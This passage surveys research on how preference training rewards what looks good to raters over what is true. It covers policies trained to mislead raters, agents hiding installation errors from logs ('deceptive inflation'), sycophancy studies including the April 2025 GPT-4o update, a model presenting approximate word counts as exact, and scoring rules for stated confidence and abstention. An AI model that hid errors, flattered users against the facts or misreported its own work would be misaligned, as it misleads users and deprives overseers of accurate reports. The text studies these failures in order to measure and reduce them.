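A more serious criticism concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reran one of the question-answering experiments. They found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument but not the passage, and that the policy received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question.

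Under these conditions, the policy could not learn to choose correctly and the reward model could not reward correct choices, which left persuasive argument as one of the few things it could reward. In the rerun, the trained policy chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the full passage.

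They did not test the task-specific reward or repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters would still approve more of the remaining wrong answers. They found a milder problem in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters often cannot check everything either. But their paper did not mention this restriction, and it presented the training as standard practice.

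Training did make wrong answers harder for raters to catch, even though they could consult the passage. But the question-answering experiments used a reward that could not detect correctness, which is an extreme case. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but their result suggests that when the reward model has the relevant facts, this incentive can be much weaker than the incentive to be right.

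### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often have limited information when language models act as agents. A user may see an agent's final report but not the hundreds of commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the expected value under that belief. The rater's choices otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns how good each sequence of actions looks to the rater.

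In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log. If the installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the agent used a command that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −1, a hidden failure −2 because the user won't know to fix it, and skipping the installation 0. A rater who sees no message might believe there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the installation. The rater would then score a hidden failure at −0.2, which is 0.8 higher than a visible one, although it is worth 1 less. Training favours hiding errors as long as the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%.

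Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where the trained policy looks better to raters than the best policy does and makes them overestimate its results more. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when a policy gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, a successful installation may normally produce no message. If the rater suspects that the lack of a message means the agent did nothing, training can favour printing a long log, even though the rater would rather not read one.

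They prove that if the policy that looks best to raters differs in true value from the best policy, it must show at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. That difference equals the policy's average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that looks best must therefore have either a larger average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimate, which is overjustification.

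The raters in this model reason sensibly from what they see, so telling them to be more careful would not remove the problem. A developer who knows what raters see and believe could account for it when fitting the reward model. In four small tests, this corrected method found the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. The correction can fail when two outcomes look identical to the rater. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons reveals how much the rater would object to the hiding. Lang and colleagues also suggest adding some expensive judgements from raters who see everything, or letting raters question the policy about what it did.

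### When optimisation makes answers more accurate

The tilted policy amplifies correct answers just as strongly when they score higher. If 10% of answers are wrong and score 1 point lower than the correct ones, tilting with k = 2 reduces their share to 1.5%. Even with the gap of 0.41 in the worked example, where only 60% of raters prefer the correct answer, their share falls to 4.7%.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction with best-of-N on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Where the reward model scored corrections higher on average than agreement, drawing more answers made the selected one less likely to repeat the user's mistake. Where it scored agreement higher on average, drawing more answers made the selected one more likely to repeat the mistake.

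Suppose a policy trained on a mix of questions starts out answering each one wrong 10% of the time. On 80% of the questions, raters tend to notice errors, so correct answers score 1 point higher. On the other 20%, raters prefer the wrong answers, which score 1 point higher. With k = 2, training lowers the error rate to 1.5% on the first group and raises it to 45% on the second. The overall error rate barely changes, from 10% to 10.2%, but the second group now accounts for 88% of the errors, up from 20%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see almost no change, while one who relied on raters would see an improvement.

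Before training on the score, developers can check whether the reward model favours errors that raters miss by having it score answers they already know to be right or wrong, separately for each kind of question. Comparing the average scores of right and wrong answers is enough if the optimisation pressure will be low. At high pressure, they also need to count the wrong answers among the highest-scoring ones.

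## Preference for agreement with the user

Answer C tells the user that antibiotics do shorten a cold, which the user already believes. A policy is sycophantic if it endorses a belief because the user holds it, even when the belief is false. Researchers have studied sycophancy more than any other gap between preference and truth, partly because it is easy to provoke. They take a question with a known answer, add a line such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", and check whether the policy's answer changes. They need the comparison to rule out ignorance, since a policy may give answer C even to users who express no view.

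### Agreement that is not sycophantic

A reply can be polite and still correct the user, as in "Many people think so, but antibiotics act only on bacteria." It can also offer emotional support without agreeing, for example by sympathising with someone who feels ill but not recommending a useless drug. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a failure only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, and not when a reply affirms a valid claim or respects a genuine preference.

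A reply can also contradict the user's words and still be sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies "You did what's right for you". They call excessive approval of a user's actions, perspective or self-image "social sycophancy". It is harder to measure than agreement with a false claim because there is often no reference answer.

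Sometimes a policy should change its answer because of what the user says. If the user adds that a doctor has diagnosed a bacterial infection, the advice about antibiotics should change. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) judges such a change by the evidence available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. Relying on a good source can still lead to a wrong answer, and an unsupported guess can happen to be right.

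### Evidence from 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

The researchers then looked for a cause in the raters' choices. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single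 feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of only 0.24. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared an answer that agreed with the user to a bare correction and to a correction with an explanation. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

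The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. The researchers selected each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details. The reward model may have favoured a persuasive explanation over a curt reply. The 45% figure is better evidence because both answers included explanations, though only the agreeing one was selected this way.

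Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters did not necessarily share the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so they probably made some of their errors because they could not tell which argument was right.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

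### The average log-odds of agreement

Shapira and colleagues asked which patterns in raters' choices would make a reward model favour agreement. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. They then consider mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average over mixed pairs of log(p / (1 − p))

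where p is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The average covers the agreeing and correcting answers that the starting model would write.

If the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, each of these log-odds equals a difference between two scores. B is then the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. If B is positive, training under low optimisation pressure makes agreement more common.

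Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when B is negative. Suppose that all corrections of the antibiotics claim have the same score, and that the agreeing answers are of two kinds:

| Agreeing answer | Share of agreeing answers | Raters who prefer it to a correction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics help | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Also tells the user to take a relative's leftover pills | 10% | 1% | −4.60 |

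The agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons, but B is −0.09 because the log-odds of a near-certain loss are so large that one such loss outweighs eleven mild wins.

A negative B does little to prevent agreement with the user under higher pressure, because training can remove the reckless answers and keep the mildly wrong ones. If half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, tilting with k = 1 cuts the reckless answers from 5% to 0.04% of all answers but raises the mildly wrong ones from 45% to 57%. Agreement becomes less common overall only if k is below about 0.1.

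B can also have the wrong sign when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers for which B is 0.32, but the fitted reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower on average. They prove that this cannot happen if B is large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs.

### Testing reward models for a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

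The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. As the previous section described, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. The researchers measured the score gaps on answers from a different language model, which suggests a developer could use such a test to find risky prompts in advance.

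The instructions probably also made the agreeing answers more assertive, because they told the model not to admit that the user's view could be wrong. A reward model may favour assertive wording whatever the content. The questions were also imperfect. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, and agreeing with that is not really a factual error. The reward models were small, and developers often use much larger ones with private data.

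### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If agreement would otherwise become more common, the penalty is

λ = (1/k) × log(average of e^(k × score) over agreeing answers / the same average over correcting answers)

In the example with k = 1, the two averages are 1.35 and 1, so λ is 0.30. Subtracting 0.30 from the reward of every agreeing answer lowers their share from 57% back to 50%, and the reckless answers remain rare. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. The penalty keeps sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what the starting model already had.

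To apply a penalty for agreement, a developer needs a reliable way to detect it. The detector could be another language model, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the policy's internal activity. People often express a view through framing or tone, so the detector may fail to distinguish a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. Training against the penalty could also teach the policy to agree in ways the detector misses.

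The developer must also know which beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would make the policy less likely to confirm that a user is right. The researchers did not test their own version of the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

They also offer an untested conjecture about why raters reward agreement. People who judge answers to their own prompts may believe a mistake in the prompt and prefer an answer that confirms it. Independent raters would believe it less often, so their choices should produce less sycophantic reward models. A direct test would have both groups judge the same answers to the same prompts.

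### Agreement in three preference datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people prefer the more agreeable answer in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The second dataset consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, and the third, Community Alignment, records choices by annotators in five countries. A language model labelled the user's claims with categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a separate check of whether answers were inappropriately agreeable, the model's labels matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of items.

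The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
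| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, partly because the two answers being compared often agreed with the user to the same degree. When they differed, people chose the one that agreed more about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, the preference was much stronger for valid claims than for invalid moral claims, so it may mostly be a preference for answers that rightly confirm what the user said.

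Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that raters generally prefer flattery. Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion less well, since its largest margin in the table is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. The people who voted there had usually written the prompts, as the conjecture about self-agreement requires. But the datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and answers, so comparing them cannot test the conjecture.

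The results from Shapira and colleagues are compatible with a weak average preference for agreement, and training can still amplify agreement on the minority of prompts where agreement scores higher. If users are usually right in its training data, a reward model might also learn to score agreement highly in general, including when users are wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement can also come from the written criteria given to AI judges and from personal information about the user. To test the criteria, they picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained one small language model with criteria that emphasised these values and another with criteria that suppressed them. The first agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. To test personal information, they placed a matching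 user profile directly before the question. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training.

### Sycophancy from neutral data

Preference data can make a policy more sycophantic even when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open language model with published training data. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation and 32% afterwards.

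OLMo's developers used a large model to write every preferred answer and a small one to write every rejected answer in about half the training pairs. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to favour the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

A language model acting as judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Only 11 examples in the dataset contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing 60,000 examples that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour did not reduce it.

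This probably happened because the training captured a general difference between the two models. Pukdee and colleagues showed that a score fitted to such pairs measures that difference. Many slight differences in wording can move the policy towards the large model, including in how it responds to challenges. In tests with 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

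This explanation competes with the one from Shapira and colleagues, but it covers a different kind of data. The labels in these pairs recorded which model wrote each answer, and no human rater chose between them. Some of the human datasets do contain a preference for agreement, but the experiment shows that sycophancy can spread without one. Developers can reduce this spread by drawing preferred and rejected answers from many models. Pairs chosen by an AI judge from a pool of 23 models raised sycophancy by less than half as much as the full dataset.

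### Too much weight on what the user says

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that sycophancy on factual questions is an excess of a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information. They gave four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models multiple-choice questions along with a claim supporting a wrong option. They kept the claim the same and changed who made it.

The models followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party, but they followed experts and reference works far more often than the user. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models behaved much the same whether the prompt said that the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. If they had agreed merely to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user could not see the answer.

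These results describe how trained models behave, and preference training may still have caused that behaviour. A policy rewarded for agreeing with users could learn to give their claims too much weight, and keep doing so even when there is no user to please. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a related theoretical account in which a model treats approval as accuracy, so agreeing is rational given its mistaken view of the world.

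A less sycophantic model may simply be more stubborn. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had first got wrong, so Opus 5 often kept a wrong answer when it had good reason to change. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less likely to adopt suggestions from either users or credible sources, even when the instructions mentioned only the user.

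This also affects how to read the OLMo results, because some of the 11 challenges cited a textbook, an expert or published research. A model that changed its answer in response to those challenges may have been giving weight to reported evidence. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on that test. Developers therefore need to measure both how often a model resists unsupported claims and how often it accepts well-supported ones.

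### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product came from an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

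OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It gave no measurements of how much each change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

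If the reward is a weighted sum, a modest change in the weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while user feedback scores agreement 1.5 points above the correction. If user feedback has 30% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25. If user feedback has 50% of the weight, agreement leads by 0.25, and training pushes the policy toward agreement instead.

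Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which looked good, and a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the positive results. The user trial was not an independent check, because it relied on thumbs-up ratings and preferences, much like the new reward signal. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when users' ratings were good.

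### Users' trust in sycophantic advice

Cheng and colleagues tested whether users notice and reject sycophancy when they ask for personal advice. They first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models, which approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In those cases the models approved of conduct that other people condemned, although the community's verdict is a judgment rather than an established fact.

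The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

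People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again. In one experiment, the researchers varied tone separately from content. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to people's judgements of the conflict or their willingness to repair it, so making a sycophantic model sound less friendly would probably not remove the harm. Telling people the advice came from an AI system did not reduce the effect either.

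The experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, not whether people later apologised. Still, they show why more feedback from the same users may not correct a reward model. Users who became more convinced that they were right also rated the advice higher, so a reward model fitted to those ratings would score that advice higher.

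## Honesty and stated confidence

A model is honest when its assertions match what its internal information supports, whether or not they are true. Suppose one policy tells users that antibiotics shorten a cold because it learned that myth from its training text. Another has learned that the claim is false but repeats it because agreeing with users earns a high score. Only the second policy is dishonest, although both make the same false claim.

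### Truth, honesty and calibration

Suppose that someone asks four policies whether antibiotics shorten a cold:

| Case | What the policy's information supports | What it says | Correct? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | Yes | "Yes" | No | Yes |
| Lucky guess stated as knowledge | Neither answer | "Certainly not" | Yes | No |
| Lie that happens to be true | Yes | "No" | Yes | No |
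| Admission of ignorance | Neither answer | "I don't know" | Neither | Yes |

A check on correctness would reward lucky guesses and lies that happen to be true, and penalise sincere errors. A lucky guess stated with "certainly" counts as dishonest because the policy had no basis for that confidence.

Calibration is a property of many statements taken together. If a calibrated model says "60% sure" a hundred times, about 60 of those answers are right. A model can be calibrated without being honest. Suppose its information makes half of a set of claims 90% likely and the other half 10% likely. If it says "50%" every time and half of the claims turn out true, it is perfectly calibrated, but it has hidden which claims are likely. A model can also be honest but badly calibrated, if it reports the 90% confidence its information supports but is right only 70% of the time.

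### What the text of an answer leaves out

A reward model whose only inputs are a prompt and an answer has to give the same text the same score. If the sincerely mistaken policy and the deceptive one both write answer C, they get the same reward. More comparisons would not help tell the two policies apart, because the raters see the same text too.

In an example from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model wrote a word count after each sentence. At least one count was apparently wrong. The model had written in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate, but it presented the counts as exact. Someone who read only the letter would take the error for a slip.

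Comparing several answers can expose a problem that no single answer shows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Any one of these could be a sincere error, but together they show that the model's information did not single out a date. Tests for sycophancy also rely on comparing answers.

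The reply is right about guesses that vary and answers that depend on the audience. It fails for a policy that always gives every user answer C, because a sincerely mistaken policy would do the same. Ordinary RLHF also scores each answer separately, so the reward does not reflect patterns across answers even when they exist. To tell the two policies apart, a developer needs evidence beyond the answers, such as the model's reasoning or internal activity.

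### Scoring stated confidence

If the correct answer is known, a simple rule can reward honest confidence. The Brier score penalises a stated confidence q by (q − 1)² if the answer is right and by q² if it is wrong. When an answer is right with probability p, the average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term does not depend on what the model says, and the second is zero only when q = p. For a model that is 60% sure, and right 60% of the time, the penalties are:

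| Stated confidence | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. But if the Brier score is used on its own, a policy could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty.

If the reward is only a squared penalty on the error in stated confidence, a policy can avoid any penalty by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding a point for a correct answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², so the policy does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that is 60% likely to be right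 earns −0.07 on average even with honest confidence, while a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from which they had removed some of the supporting text. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while adding the Brier term gave 62.1% and 0.03. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to six other datasets, where the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness alone and 0.40 before training.

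A preference score rewards candour only if raters do. Suppose confident wording scores 0.4 above hedged wording when the answer is right and 0.6 below it when the answer is wrong. If the policy believes its answer is right with probability p, confident wording has the higher expected score when 0.4 × p is greater than 0.6 × (1 − p), or when p is above 60%. But if raters miss the error and confident wording scores 0.4 higher either way, it has the higher expected score however little the policy knows. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text.

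### Reward models and confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that state more confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. They took answers from the benchmark RewardBench and added a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence rating. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it had the high rating, whether it was the better or the worse answer in its RewardBench pair.

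Language models trained by RLHF or direct preference optimisation showed the same tendency on multiple-choice questions. They put most of their confidence ratings near the top of the scale, while the same models before preference training spread theirs more widely. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence ratings, so the reward models probably did not learn this from raters' reactions to such numbers. They may have learned raters' general preference for assertive writing and applied it to confidence ratings.

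Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers the high rating on answers that raters chose and the low rating on answers they rejected. With a Llama model on school mathematics problems, this lowered calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

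reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

An answer that scores 1 point above average gains a point if its stated confidence is 100% and loses a point if it is 0%. Both repairs reduced overconfidence without needing any known correct answers. Because they don't use correct answers, they tie confidence to the score instead of the truth, so a false answer that raters like still gets a higher reward when its stated confidence is high. The adjusted reward is also not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in stated confidence, so the best rating is always 0% or 100%, never a value in between such as 60%.

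### Calibration before and after training

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Its plots for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to open questions in more than 650 experiments. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the chat models built from them were overconfident. In one family, the version trained only to imitate good answers stayed better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference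 optimisation.

They attribute this to the logarithmic loss used in text prediction, which is a proper scoring rule. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right 60% of the time, moving some of that probability elsewhere would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Maximising a reward does not correct such mismatches. Suppose a starting model answers X 60% of the time and Y 40%, matching how often each is right. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, X averages 0.6 and Y averages 0.4. At k = 10, the tilted policy answers X 92% of the time, although X is still right only 60% of the time.

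Poor calibration also has causes other than preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, probably because they could not predict their final answer at the start.

More recent measurements also show that chat models are worse calibrated than base models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and chat versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. The chat versions were about 5 percentage points more accurate, but their average calibration error was 15.8 points higher. The increase in error ranged from 5 points for the largest Llama model to 36 for the smallest Gemma. Most of it came from the training, and a small part came from the chat format.

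The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. When the researchers asked for a percentage, confidence averaged 18 points higher than when the same answer came from the user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining. These comparisons reflect the combined effect of everything developers do after pretraining, so they do not isolate the effect of human preferences.

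*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method by comparing versions of one small model trained on the same data in different ways. Imitation kept the model's confidence well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation made calibration worse. The preferred answers were correct labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or blanks. No human rater chose between them, so a human preference for confident wording cannot explain the result.

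### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace overconfidence to how tests award points. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, and developers who train for such tests will favour the model that guesses.

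"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The nine included SWE-bench, which runs unit tests on software patches. Unit tests are not swayed by confident prose, but they give an empty patch and a wrong one the same score of zero. The incentive to guess therefore comes from the grading rule, and replacing human preference with a correctness check does not remove it.

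Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, answering earns more than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. The developer can choose the confidence t above which answering is worthwhile:

| Answer only if more than | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% sure | 0 |
| 50% sure | 1 |
| 75% sure | 3 |
| 90% sure | 9 |

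Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the question, so that one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales the rewards to keep them bounded, then averages them over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. The result is the reward Damani and colleagues used, a point for correctness minus the Brier penalty.

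The proposal treats all errors as equally bad, and it fits short factual questions better than long answers that mix true and false claims. It also addresses only why confident errors survive later training. Pretraining itself produces some errors, even in calibrated models. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

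Some tests now penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one that subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one and gives zero for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters came third on hallucination rate, at 8%. It presumably stores far fewer facts than larger models, so a low rate must partly reflect abstaining more often.

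### Rewards for admitting ignorance

The same idea works as a training reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions using retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 7.6% | 39.7% |
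| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Reward of 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Compared with that reward, treating abstention as neutral lowered accuracy by 3.7 points but halved the number of wrong answers.

The reward for abstaining sets the confidence threshold below which a model does better to abstain than to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, answering with confidence p earns 2p − 1 on average. A reward of 0 for abstaining therefore puts the threshold at 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. By the same calculation, a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 25% and a reward of 0.5 raises it to 75%. When Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, the model abstained on 15.4% and 33.7% of questions, respectively. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning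 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off and recommends moderate rewards for abstaining.

A fixed reward can also teach a model to stop answering. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the abstention trap. Group relative policy optimisation compares a group of answers to the same question. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores above the group's average. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the scores are all equal and learning stops. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, their Llama model abstained on 53.6% of questions and answered 34.9% correctly, down from 38.7% before training.

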